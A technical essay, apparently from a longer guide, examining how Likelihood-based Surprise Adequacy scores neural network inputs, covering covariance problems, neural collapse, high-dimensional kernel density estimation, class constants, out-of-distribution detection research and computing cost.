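Shrinkage towards the average variance adapts to the scale of the activations, unlike a tiny fixed ε. In the CIFAR-100 example, α = 0.2 would give each missing direction a variance of about 0.002. An ordinary image would then gain about 37 nats from those directions, which is still too many compared with 7.5 but no longer dominates the rest of the score. Statisticians have formulas for estimating α from the data, but these are designed to produce an accurate covariance matrix, which isn't necessarily the one that ranks test inputs best.

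### A surprise of zero

Weiss and Tonella combine a variance filter with a small ε, and report that this prevents most crashes. In the rare cases where the density estimate still fails, their code returns a surprise of 0. This lets a long experiment finish, but 0 is also a valid LSA score, equivalent to an estimated density of 1.

The meaning of a score of 0 depends on the network. In the LSA ranges that Kim and colleagues set by hand in 2023, 0 is the lowest value for SVHN and the highest for Chauffeur, one of the steering networks. An input that scored 0 because the calculation failed would therefore rank among the least surprising on SVHN and among the most surprising on Chauffeur. For MNIST, 0 would fall between the ordinary seven from the earlier example, at −95, and the strange one, at 733.

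With per-class LSA, a failed fit affects every input that the network assigns to the class. Suppose a tester scores 10,000 images in ten equal classes and the fit fails for the sevens. All 1,000 images classified as sevens then score 0. If the other scores are mostly positive, the sevens end up at the bottom of the list, and the tester may label the top 2,000 images without seeing any of them. If the other scores are mostly negative, the sevens land near the top and take half of those 2,000 places, whether or not they are unusual.

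It is safer to record these scores as missing and rank that class in another way. The documentation for dnn-tip, Weiss and Tonella's toolkit, suggests the Mahalanobis distance as a faster and numerically stable alternative with similar results. Mahalanobis distances and LSA scores are on different scales, so the tester would have to convert both to p-values before merging the lists.

### Neural collapse

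Long training can make all these problems more common through neural collapse, the shrinking of each class's final traces described earlier. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) documented this collapse in image classifiers in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks of three types on seven datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. As training continued, the covariance matrix within each class tended to zero, and a matrix of zeros has no usable direction.

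Before that limit, collapse doesn't by itself make the matrix singular. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) defines collapse by comparing the variance within classes with the distance between their means. This ratio can be tiny even if a class varies equally in every direction. If all deviations from a class's mean become 1,000 times smaller, the covariance matrix shrinks by a factor of a million, but whitening cancels the change. If the deviations of new inputs shrink by the same factor, every score in the class falls by 884 nats in a layer with 128 neurons, and the ranking stays the same.

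Problems can arise before the covariance matrix becomes impossible to invert. Computers usually store activations as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are about 10⁻⁷ apart near 1. If a neuron's standard deviation falls to that level, its covariances mostly reflect rounding. As variances shrink, a fixed ε that was once negligible can exceed them. The activations of new inputs may also vary more than those of the training images, which the network has fitted closely. If the new deviations are ten times as large in every direction, even ordinary images will get extremely high novelty scores.

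A variance threshold calculated over the whole training set won't detect the collapse of variance within classes. Papyan and colleagues split the total covariance into a part within classes and a part between class means, and only the within-class part collapses. Suppose a neuron averages 1 for one of ten equal-sized classes and 0 for the others, with a variance of 10⁻⁸ within each class. Its variance over the whole set is about 0.09, far above the usual threshold of 10⁻⁵, so the neuron is kept even though its variance in each class's covariance matrix is only 10⁻⁸.

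Fitting one density estimate to all the classes together doesn't solve the problem either. The means of ten classes vary in at most nine directions. If the variation within classes disappears, a layer with 128 neurons has at least 119 directions with almost no variance.

None of the published LSA failures clearly comes from neural collapse. On CIFAR-100, all 64 neurons had a variance above 10⁻² over the whole training set, and the matrix became usable once there were enough traces. That network classified only 50.54% of test images correctly, but networks in newer testing research are often more accurate and train for longer. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained theirs for 100 to 500 epochs, and one reached 95.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

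According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), the deepest layer of a practical network usually varies less within classes than intermediate layers do, but it rarely collapses completely. A tester who finds very small variances in the last hidden layer can therefore try an earlier layer before changing the covariance matrix.

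## What happens to the estimate in high dimensions

The software can compute a score if the covariance matrix has an inverse, even when the density estimate is inaccurate. For a layer with 128 neurons, 5,000 traces are far too few to estimate the density accurately. A tester therefore needs to know what LSA measures instead, and whether it still ranks inputs sensibly.

### The curse of dimensionality

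Statisticians call this shortage the curse of dimensionality. The number of observations a density estimate needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes *Density Estimation* state that the squared error of a KDE shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of traces and d is the number of neurons, if the true density has bounded second derivatives and the tester picks the best bandwidth. Halving the squared error takes 2.4 times as many traces with one neuron, 11 times as many with ten, and 8.6 billion times as many with 128.

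*The curse of dimensionality* applies the same rate to 100 observations of one variable. Ignoring constants, the same accuracy would require about six times as many observations with three variables, and over 600 times as many with eight. Replacing the KDE with another general-purpose method wouldn't improve the rate, because no estimator can converge faster for all densities of that smoothness. A faster rate requires stronger assumptions, such as that the density is Gaussian.

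Silverman's textbook *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (1986) gives the number of points a KDE needs to estimate the height of a standard Gaussian at its peak with an average squared error below 10% of the squared height. Both the kernel and the data are Gaussian, so the error has an exact formula, which also gives the last row below.

| Width of the trace (d) | Points needed |
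|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 10 | 842,000 |
| 128 | about 10¹²⁶ |

This standard is stricter than a tester needs. A squared error of 10% is an error of about 30% in the density itself, or 0.3 nats, while the ordinary and strange sevens in the earlier example differed by 828 nats. An estimate could be wrong by a factor of a million, or 14 nats, and still rank those two correctly.

The notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe precise estimation of a high-dimensional density as hopeless and suggest estimating the density smoothed by the kernel instead. If the tester keeps the bandwidth fixed, the error of this estimate shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, d. This approach seems to suit LSA, since Scott's rule gives a wide kernel that hardly narrows as traces accumulate. But the error also has a constant factor that can grow exponentially with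 d, so the rate alone doesn't show whether 5,000 traces are enough.

### Three ranges of bandwidth

Biroli and Mézard studied this question by letting n and d grow while the ratio (log n)/d stays fixed. For 5,000 traces of 128 values each, the ratio is 0.067. They found that the estimate behaves in three ways, depending on the bandwidth. The table applies their formulas to Gaussian traces in whitened coordinates, where a kernel with a bandwidth of 1 is as wide as the data.

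| Bandwidth for n = 5,000, d = 128 | Behaviour of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Above 1.86 | It stays close to its average over possible training sets, with ordinary Gaussian errors |
| 1.58 to 1.86 | It still stays close to that average, but large errors are more common than a Gaussian would allow |
| Below 1.58 | A few training traces supply almost all of it, and its typical value is far below the average |

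Scott's rule gives a bandwidth of 0.94, well inside the lowest range. For Gaussian data, Biroli and Mézard prove that the bandwidth that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true density and the estimate is also in the lowest range.

A simulation with 164 points in 51 dimensions illustrates the difference. It kept one test point fixed, drew 100,000 training sets, and computed the density at the test point for each. With a bandwidth of 3, the logarithm of the estimate clustered around the logarithm of the average estimate. With a bandwidth of 0.9, it clustered around a lower value, because a few unusual training sets gave very large estimates that raised the average.

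Their theory also describes how unequal the contributions are. Suppose two training traces are picked at random, each with probability proportional to its contribution to the density. With 5,000 traces, 128 neurons and Scott's rule, both picks would be the same trace about 65% of the time, compared with 0.02% if all traces contributed equally. These formulas describe the limit of very large d, but a simulation with 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted divergence.

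LSA is less affected by this than the density is, because it uses the density's logarithm. In the lowest range, the density at a given point can change by a large factor from one training set to another, but the score changes by only a few nats.

### How many traces would be enough

A result about importance sampling gives the number of traces needed for the estimate to settle near its average. Importance sampling estimates an average over one distribution from weighted samples of another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the necessary and sufficient number of samples is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

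In a KDE, the samples are the training traces, and each trace's weight is the height of its kernel at the test point. The second distribution is the training distribution reweighted by these heights, so it shows where the traces that determine the exact average lie.

The divergence is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Suppose the traces are exactly Gaussian and whitened, and the new trace x is typical, so its squared distance from the mean is d. Let a = h²/(1+h²). The weighted distribution is then also Gaussian, with its centre at (1−a)x and a variance of a in every direction. Its divergence from the training distribution gives the threshold:

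log n ≈ (d/2) × [a + (1−a)² − 1 − log a]

Biroli and Mézard reach the same formula for the upper edge of their lowest range. The table uses Scott's factor for 5,000 traces (ln 5,000 ≈ 8.5). The third column gives the standard deviation of the log weights under the weighted distribution, which shows how sharp the threshold is.

| Width (d) | Threshold for log n | Blur around the threshold | Traces needed at this bandwidth |
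|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 2.1 | 660 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 7,200 |
| 64 | 18.6 | 4.4 | 120 million |
| 128 | 32.7 | 5.9 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |

With ten neurons, 5,000 traces are probably enough. With 20, they are near the threshold, where the bounds from Chatterjee and Diaconis don't show whether they are enough. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes this gap with a simple necessary and sufficient condition. With 64 or 128 neurons, 5,000 traces are certainly too few. For 128, the lower bound implies that the estimate has less than a 6% chance of reaching even half its average value.

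The sample almost never contains the close traces that would determine the exact average. Those traces are about 9.4 away from the new trace, while most training traces are about 16 away and the nearest of 5,000 is typically about 13 away.

In this case, the true density at the new trace corresponds to an LSA of about 182. The true density blurred by the kernel would give 192, but a KDE with 5,000 traces typically gives about 212. The lack of nearby traces therefore distorts the score more than the blurring does. If each error were the same for every input, the ranking wouldn't change.

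### A soft nearest-neighbour distance

At Scott's bandwidth, LSA in a wide layer is roughly the squared whitened distance to the nearest training trace, divided by 2h², plus a constant for the class. It is a soft version of this distance because other close traces contribute a little. The second-nearest trace is typically only about 0.15 farther away than the nearest, but contributes roughly an eighth as much. The ordinary seven in the earlier example had an unusually large gap of 1, so its nearest trace dominated more than is typical.

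For Gaussian data, this score also follows the Mahalanobis distance. With 128 neurons, raising the squared distance from the mean by 1 raises the squared distance to the nearest trace by about 0.75.

The rest of the variation in LSA comes from which training traces happen to be close to the input. Among typical new inputs, differences in distance from the mean produce a standard deviation of about 7 nats in LSA, and the chance positions of the training traces produce one of 3 or 4 nats. In this idealised case, LSA and the Mahalanobis distance should therefore correlate at a little under 0.9, even though LSA is computed from individual traces and the Mahalanobis distance only from their mean and covariance.

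Kim and colleagues measured such correlations in 2023 by ranking the same inputs with LSA, the Mahalanobis distance and their own distance-based score, which the table calls the distance ratio. Their printed formula for the Mahalanobis distance omits the inverse of the covariance matrix. This is probably a misprint, because they list an inversion among the computations it requires. The table gives Spearman's rank correlations.

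| Network | LSA and Mahalanobis distance | LSA and distance ratio | Mahalanobis distance and distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SVHN | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Dave-2 | 0.73 | not defined | not defined |
| Chauffeur | 0.88 | not defined | not defined |

The correlations between LSA and the Mahalanobis distance range from 0.67 to 0.94, some above and some below the idealised figure. Part of the disagreement on MNIST may come from LSA's class constants, which the Mahalanobis distance lacks. These constants can't explain the correlation of 0.73 for Dave-2, where a single estimate covers all the training data. Dave-2's traces may form several clusters, which would make distance from the mean a poor guide to distance from the nearest trace.

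The nearest-neighbour account can hold despite the correlation of 0.10 on CIFAR-10, because the distance-based score is a ratio and doesn't use whitened coordinates. Suppose one input is 3 away from its nearest trace, which is 6 away from the nearest trace of another class, so the ratio is 0.5. A second input is 2 away from its nearest trace, which is also 2 away from the nearest trace of another class, so the ratio is 1. The first input is farther from the training data, but the second gets the higher ratio because it is closer to a class boundary.

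The Mahalanobis distance also has a low correlation with the ratio on CIFAR-10, so the disagreement isn't specific to density estimation. Kim and colleagues note that LSA and the Mahalanobis distance also detect attacks similarly at this layer. On BIM-B, their ROC-AUC values are 99.63% and 99.27%, compared with 65.61% for the ratio. On C&W, they are 50.26% and 48.86%, compared with 79.88% for the ratio. A direct test would compare LSA with the plain distance to the nearest trace in whitened coordinates, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure that distance.

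The sampling experiment described earlier fitted the score to a random 10% of the training data, which removes the nearest trace for about nine inputs in ten. In the idealised Gaussian model with 128 neurons, scores from the full data and from the sample should have a correlation of roughly 0.8. The measured rank correlations were higher on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and for Dave-2 (0.92) and Chauffeur (0.97). The ranking therefore depends less on individual traces than the model predicts. This may be because real test inputs vary more in their distance from the training data as a whole, or because their traces occupy fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons.

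### Do activations fill all the dimensions?

The calculation assumes that traces vary independently in all 128 directions. If a layer's activations mostly follow a few patterns instead, the effective dimension might be only 10. By the table above, 5,000 traces would then probably be enough.

This is a good objection to applying the calculation to a round kernel in the original coordinates, such as the one in Feinman and colleagues' code. Suppose the traces have a variance of 1 in ten directions and 0.01 in the other 118, and the kernel has a width of 0.54 in every direction. Under Biroli and Mézard's formula, which also covers unequal variances, the ten main directions add 6.5 nats to the threshold and the other 118 together add only 0.1. The kernel is so wide compared with the spread in the minor directions that it hardly responds to them.

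Whitening removes this advantage, because it makes the kernel ten times narrower in the minor directions than in the main ones. Every direction then contributes equally to the distance between two traces, and the threshold returns to 32.7 nats. If the 118 minor directions contain only noise, most of that distance comes from noise.

Variation in the minor directions may not be only noise. Suppose a strange input differs from the nearest training trace by 0.3 in one minor direction, which is three standard deviations. The round kernel adds about 0.15 nats for this difference, and the whitened kernel adds about 5. The round kernel gives a more stable density estimate because it gives little weight to such differences, but they may be what a tester is looking for.

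Moriyama shows that kernel methods can adapt to a low effective dimension in the related problem of predicting an outcome from several variables. If the outcome depends on only a few combinations of the variables, using a very wide kernel in the irrelevant directions makes the best convergence rate depend on the number of relevant directions. But the outcome defines which directions are relevant. LSA has no outcome to predict, and in plain density estimation, widening the kernel only flattens the estimate.

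Traces could also lie near a curved surface. The notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the example of points on a circle, which is a one-dimensional curve even though the points vary in both directions of the plane. Whitening only stretches and rotates such a curve, so the nearest neighbours along it stay close and the KDE can still work. With 128 neurons, however, even slight noise around the surface matters if it fills directions in which the surface hardly varies, because whitening enlarges the noise. With no noise, the density on the curve is infinite, and cross-validation on squared error picks a bandwidth of zero.

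A tester who doesn't know the effective dimension can compute, for each held-out input, the largest share of the density that comes from a single trace. If this share is usually below 1%, many traces contribute to the estimate. If it is often above 50%, the score is close to a nearest-neighbour distance. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a similar check for importance sampling, where they consider the more common check, the variance of the weighted samples, unreliable.

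### Projecting to fewer dimensions first

The tester can also reduce the number of dimensions before fitting the KDE, for example by keeping only the leading principal components. The sample-size formula shows how many the tester could keep. With Scott's rule and Gaussian data, the estimate settles near its average with at most the following numbers of dimensions:

| Traces in the group | Largest number of dimensions |
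|---|---|
| 500 | 14 |
| 5,000 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 26 |

These are upper limits. The threshold is gradual, so keeping fewer directions would be safer, about ten for a group of 5,000. Collecting more data hardly raises the limit, so staying within it would mean discarding most of a typical layer's directions.

Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that a reliable density estimate isn't enough to make a good detector. In their variance-threshold experiment on MNIST, LSA detected most attacks better with 70 neurons than with all 128, but much worse with only four. With 70 neurons, the threshold for log n is still about 20, far above the 8.5 that corresponds to 5,000 traces per class, so the improvement can't have come from a reliable density estimate. With four neurons, the threshold is only about 4.3, so 5,000 traces are plenty, and the poor detection probably comes from the information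 lost with the other neurons.

Even with four neurons, where density estimation should work well, LSA didn't clearly beat the simpler Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was better on BIM-A (73.12% against 57.15%), BIM-B (82.90% against 73.41%) and JSMA (79.88% against 76.54%). LSA was slightly better on FGSM and much better on C&W, where the Mahalanobis distance was worse than chance at 32.10%.

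Those four neurons had the highest variance, but ten principal components might keep more of the useful information because each component can combine all the neurons. Comparing LSA with the Mahalanobis distance on the same ten components would help show whether the KDE adds anything.

The notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe another way to avoid the curse of dimensionality, which is to assume that some variables are independent. If all of them are, the joint density is the product of 128 one-dimensional densities, and 5,000 traces are enough to estimate each one well. A less drastic version links some pairs of neurons in a graph without loops and estimates only one- and two-dimensional densities. The first version can't detect unusual combinations of ordinary values, and the second detects them only through the linked pairs.

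## Whether low density means an unfamiliar input

With 5,000 traces and 128 neurons, LSA is closer to a nearest-neighbour distance than to a density. More data or a better estimator could in principle fix this, but even if a tester knew the exact density, a low value wouldn't always mean an unfamiliar input.

### Classes have different zero points

Every score includes the constant ½ log(det S) of the predicted class, which is lower for a compact class. Suppose the traces of the ones have the same shape as those of the sevens, but half the standard deviation in every direction. Whitening cancels the difference in size, so an ordinary image of a one is as far from its nearest trace as an ordinary image of a seven is from its own. However, the ones occupy a volume 2¹²⁸ times smaller, so their density is 2¹²⁸ times higher and their scores are 128 × log 2, or about 89 nats, lower.

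In the idealised Gaussian layer from the last section, the scores of ordinary inputs within a single class have a standard deviation of only about 8 nats. But if an ordinary image of a seven scores −95, as in the earlier example, an equally ordinary image of a one scores −184. An apparent one would have to be 17.3 away from its nearest trace, instead of 12, to score as high as that seven. A tester who labels the highest-scoring images first would see almost every seven before any ones except the strangest.

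The constants can also make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose typical scores in two equally common classes differ by 89 nats, an attack raises every score by 50 nats, and scores vary little within each class. Within either class, every attacked image scores above every normal one, so the ROC-AUC is 100%. When the classes are pooled, attacked images in the compact class score below normal images in the other class, and the ROC-AUC falls to 75%.

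The constant is the same for every input in a class, so it can't identify which of those inputs are unusual. One argument for using the raw score anyway is that the network may make more errors in a spread-out class, which has fewer training examples per unit of volume. But a tester who suspects that a class is error-prone can label a small random sample from it.

Ranking scores within each class removes the constant. The safest method is to apply the held-out comparison described earlier for combining layers separately to each predicted class. An input classified as a 1 that scores higher than 99% of the held-out inputs in its class is then as unusual as an input classified as a 7 that does the same in its own class.

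Ranking the test inputs of a class only against each other is worse than comparing them with held-out inputs of that class. Suppose the network assigns 1,000 test images to each of the ten digits, and 300 of the images it classifies as sevens are traffic signs. Labelling the top-scoring tenth of every class takes 1,000 labels and finds at most 100 signs. If all 300 signs score above the 99th percentile of the held-out sevens, labelling every image above its class's held-out 99th percentile takes about 400 labels and finds all the signs.

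Percentiles require enough held-out data. In CIFAR-100, holding out 100 of the 500 training images per class leaves 400 for the density estimate and gives percentiles in steps of 1%. Inputs that score above every held-out image in their class tie at the top percentile. The tester can order them by how many standard deviations their scores lie above the class's held-out mean.

### Density depends on the coordinates

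The density depends on which numbers the tester records. Suppose the tester multiplies every trace by an invertible matrix M. If the kernel's shape follows the covariance of the traces, whitened distances stay the same and every score changes by log |det M|, so the ranking stays the same. With a round kernel, the ranking can change.

A nonlinear transformation can reverse the ranking even if it loses no information. The sigmoid is an activation function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron's value before the sigmoid follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The table gives the LSA of two inputs, computed from the exact density rather than an estimate.

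| | Value 0 before the sigmoid | Value 6 before the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| LSA before the sigmoid | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| LSA after the sigmoid | 0.6 | −2.0 |

Before the sigmoid, the value 6 is two standard deviations from the mean and more surprising than 0. The sigmoid squeezes large values into a narrow range just below 1, which raises the density there. It compresses the scale about 405-fold around 6 but only fourfold around 0, so the novelty score falls by 6.0 nats for 6 and by 1.4 nats for 0.

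*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that an invertible change of coordinates can put points in almost any order of density, even if it alters only one coordinate. The result holds for any continuous density that is positive everywhere on a convex region. Converting the data to a standard Gaussian doesn't help, because in two or more dimensions another invertible change can swap the densities of any two points and leave the overall distribution unchanged.

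In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reply that a point with zero density has zero density in any coordinate system. If foreign inputs never occur in the training distribution, a perfect model will therefore always rank them lowest in density. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere, and that anomalies may well have some chance of occurring.

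The reply from Zhang and colleagues has limited force for LSA. Many of the errors a tester looks for occur on ordinary images from the training distribution, where the density isn't zero. The argument also requires an invertible transformation. A classifier's layers usually aren't invertible, so two kinds of image that never overlap in pixel space can produce the same activations.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' activations overlapped heavily with the cats', because training had not required the network to tell them apart. No density estimate can separate inputs whose activations are the same, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with a ROC-AUC of only 53.7%.

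Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of both familiar and foreign images, and treated its remaining error as unavoidable for any method that uses those activations. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might do better. Still, the linear classifier had the advantage over LSA of training on foreign images. Even with a very large network, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, its ROC-AUC on a difficult set of foreign images was below 0.95.

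### Comparing two densities

A tester can avoid the problem with coordinates by dividing the density of strange inputs by that of familiar ones, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But the tester must first specify how strange inputs are distributed. Le Lan and Dinh note that one can read the plain density score as a ratio in which strange inputs are spread uniformly. LSA therefore also makes an assumption about strange inputs, and what counts as uniform depends on whether the tester records activations before or after the sigmoid.

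In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, a badly wrong density model detects foreign inputs better than the exact density does. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and foreign ones a Gaussian centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the familiar inputs ranks points by their distance from 0 and gives a ROC-AUC of 85.5%. A model centred far below 0 ranks larger values as stranger and approaches 92.1%, the best possible result, because the foreign inputs happen to lie above the familiar ones.

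They found something similar in real activations. They fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class in a layer of ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The fit to familiar images got worse, but detection of unfamiliar ones improved at every step. This gives reason to doubt that whitening always helps LSA, although the experiment used Gaussians around class means instead of a KDE.

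A tester could fit a second KDE to activations from a broad collection of other images and subtract its log density from the familiar class's. This would help most with failures that resemble the collection. In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept only the 32 principal components that worked best for detecting one foreign dataset, which improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of two others.

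### The densest point isn't typical

The density of a standard Gaussian is highest at its mean, but in 128 dimensions a sample almost never falls near it because the region around the mean has a tiny volume. The squared distance from the mean averages 128, so a typical point is about 11.3 away.

Under the exact density, LSA is 117.6 nats at the mean and about 181.6 nats at a typical point, a gap of 64 nats. Typical scores have a standard deviation of 8 nats, so an input at the mean looks eight standard deviations less surprising than a typical one, even though the training set contains nothing like it.

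The KDE has the same problem. With 5,000 traces, the nearest trace is about 8.9 from the mean and about 13 from a typical new input. The estimated scores are roughly 162 for the mean and 212 for the new input, so the gap is still about 50 nats.

An input with muted activations can therefore look very familiar, provided the activations are close to the class mean rather than to zero. If all its deviations from the class mean are half the usual size, its exact score is 48 nats below that of an ordinary input. But suppose 20 of the 128 neurons have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for the class. A blank image that leaves them at zero puts each one 3.3 standard deviations below its mean, which adds 111 nats to the score. Even if all the other neurons are exactly at their means, the image scores 47 nats above an ordinary input.

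Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a density model can assign higher density to unfamiliar images than to images like its training data. They trained Glow, a neural network that computes an exact density for an image's pixels, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles. The trained model assigned higher density to SVHN's images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's test images. The average difference was about 1.1 bits per pixel value, or roughly 2,300 nats per image. The same error occurred with two other types of density model, and averaging five Glow models didn't correct it.

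"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" explains that a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN images higher density because SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with pixel values that have a similar mean but vary less. Fading images towards grey also raised their density, and images of a single colour had the highest density of all. A model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images higher density than SVHN images.

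A follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), proposed flagging inputs whose log density is either unusually high or unusually low. For LSA, a tester would measure how far an input's score is from the average score of held-out inputs in the same class. In the idealised layer, the score of an input at the class mean would be 50 nats from that average.

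A two-sided score could waste labels, however, because an input unusually close to the mean of its class may be foreign or may just be a very clear seven that the network gets right. Such a score is therefore better for finding foreign inputs than for finding ordinary errors.

Zhang and colleagues reject typicality as the explanation for the SVHN result. They argue that SVHN images should have no density under CIFAR-10's true distribution, so the model must be wrong. A very small error is enough to make foreign images more likely than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 foreign ones. If a model moves 1% of the probability to the foreign images, spread evenly, each of them becomes slightly more likely than any familiar one. The average negative log probability of familiar images rises by only 0.01, which a tester would hardly notice. *Further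 Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) also treats model error as a possible cause, and notes that some other density models do rank such foreign images correctly.

They also prove that no single score detects every kind of foreign input. If the familiar data are Gaussian, foreign inputs can all lie along one line through the mean, at the same range of distances as familiar ones. Their densities then fall in the same range as those of familiar inputs, so a two-sided score misses them too.

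LSA is less prone to the error that Zhang and colleagues describe. A neural density model can assign high density to a region with no training data, but a KDE assigns high density only near training traces, with distance measured in whitened coordinates. The effect of muted deviations occurs in activations as well as pixels, because it comes from the geometry of high dimensions. Activations also have the overlap that Li and colleagues found with cats and dogs, which is absent from the pixels.

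### Carlini–Wagner images on MNIST

Low density seems to fail as a sign of an unfamiliar input for the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack on MNIST, where LSA's ROC-AUC at the last hidden layer was only 37.96%. The distance-based score reached 99.10% at the same layer, so the activations do contain the information needed to tell attacked images from originals. Kim and colleagues concluded that the attacked images are less surprising than the originals, and their plot of the sorted scores shows the two groups' curves crossing.

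Class constants could cause this, because an attack moves an image to another predicted class, which may be more compact. The attacked images could also lie unusually close to the middle of their new class. Neither explanation is enough to explain a result below 50%, because if attacked images simply scored lower, the logistic regression behind the ROC-AUC could learn to treat low scores as suspicious, and the result would be about 62%.

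Kim and colleagues got very different results for the same attack and layer in their later study of variance thresholds. The table also shows what the LSA result would be if the detector had learned the opposite direction.

| Neurons kept | LSA | LSA, direction reversed | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.47% | 38.53% | 32.10% |
| 70 | 61.64% | 38.36% | 90.07% |
| 111 | 64.45% | 35.55% | 86.15% |
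| 120 | 33.64% | 66.36% | 86.24% |
| 128 | 68.88% | 31.12% | 85.85% |

Going from 111 neurons to 120 lowers the LSA result by 31 points, and adding the last eight raises it by 35. The added neurons hardly vary, and they change the results for the other four attacks by less than a point. The Mahalanobis distance, which uses the same covariance matrix, also barely changes. Reversing the result for 120 neurons gives 66.36%, which is between the results for 111 and 128 neurons.

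The most likely explanation is that LSA ranked the images similarly each time, but the detector with 120 neurons learned the opposite direction from the other two. This is an inference, because Kim and colleagues report only the ROC-AUC, not the direction.

A detector can learn the wrong direction because logistic regression on a single score follows the difference between the two groups' means, whereas ROC-AUC depends on ranks. Suppose five normal images score between −100 and −92, four attacked images score −110, and a fifth attacked image scores 300. The attacked images have the higher mean, so the detector treats high scores as suspicious. But four of the five attacked images score below every normal image, so the ROC-AUC is 20%. We would expect crossing curves like those in the 2018 plot if a few extreme scores shifted the mean in this way.

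Small training samples make this more likely. If the threshold study used 1% of the images for training, as the 2023 comparison of layers did, each MNIST detector was trained on only about 100 original and 100 attacked images. One image scoring 2,000 nats above the rest would shift its group's mean by 20 nats. If the scores followed a bell curve without such outliers, a detector would almost never learn the wrong direction when the true figure is 66%.

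When the ROC-AUC is near 50%, it could happen by chance about a quarter of the time. On CIFAR-100, the distance-based score detected BIM-A images with a ROC-AUC of 47.33% using 30 neurons and 52.68% using all 64. Reversing the direction of the 30-neuron score would give 52.67%, almost the same as using all 64. The Mahalanobis distance's 32.10% with four neurons on MNIST may have the same cause, so it isn't good evidence that LSA works better there.

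We still can't tell whether the C&W images usually score higher or lower than the originals. If they score higher, the detector with 120 neurons got the direction wrong. If they score lower, as Kim and colleagues concluded in 2018, the detectors with 111 and 128 neurons did well only by flagging low scores. In that case, a tester who labels the highest LSA scores first would reach most of the attacked images late, despite the reported 68.88%.

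Calculating the ROC-AUC directly from the scores, without a detector, would show whether attacked images score higher or lower than normal images. Repeating the calculation within each predicted class would show whether the class constants affect the result. If the attacked images scored lower overall but higher within their classes, the constants would explain the lower overall scores. If they also scored lower within their classes, they would really lie in denser regions than the normal images do.

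## What the score costs to compute

A tester who compares layers or checks the ranking class by class has to compute LSA many times. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of training traces, n, and the number of neurons in the layer, d.

### Where the work goes

The table breaks down the work for the MNIST example, with ten classes of 5,000 traces, 128 neurons and 10,000 test images.

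| Step | Grows with | Work in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on the training images | n | 50,000 runs |
| Store the traces | nd | 6.4 million values |
| Compute the covariance matrices | nd² | 820 million multiplications |
| Factorise them | d³ for each class | at most 21 million multiplications |
| Whiten the training traces | nd² | 410 million multiplications |
| Compare each test image with the traces of its class | nd for each image | 640,000 multiplications per image, 6.4 billion in total |

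Only the last step depends on the test images. The tester can do the others once and reuse the results until the network changes. Running the network on the test images adds no extra computation, because the tester needs its predictions anyway.

The count for the last step holds only if the software whitens the training traces once and keeps them. Anomalib does this when it fits the estimate. Kern's function in SciPy instead passes the original traces and the Cholesky factor at every call to a compiled routine, which whitens the traces again. For one class this takes about 41 million multiplications, 64 times as many as comparing one image with already whitened traces. Scoring all the images of a class in one call is therefore much faster than scoring them one at a time.

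The computing time also depends on how the software handles the covariance matrix. SciPy's *ENH*, a developers' note on *gaussian_kde*, describes replacing the inverse of the matrix with its Cholesky factor. This roughly halved the time on two benchmarks, from 1.31 to 0.65 milliseconds with few points and from 1.61 to 0.91 seconds with many.

### Fitting is linear in the number of traces

Fitting *gaussian_kde* to twice as many training traces takes about twice as long, because the fitting step computes one covariance matrix and one Cholesky factor and never compares two traces with each other. Weiss and Tonella write that a Gaussian KDE is slow to train, taking quadratic or even cubic time in the number of training inputs, but this isn't true of *gaussian_kde*.

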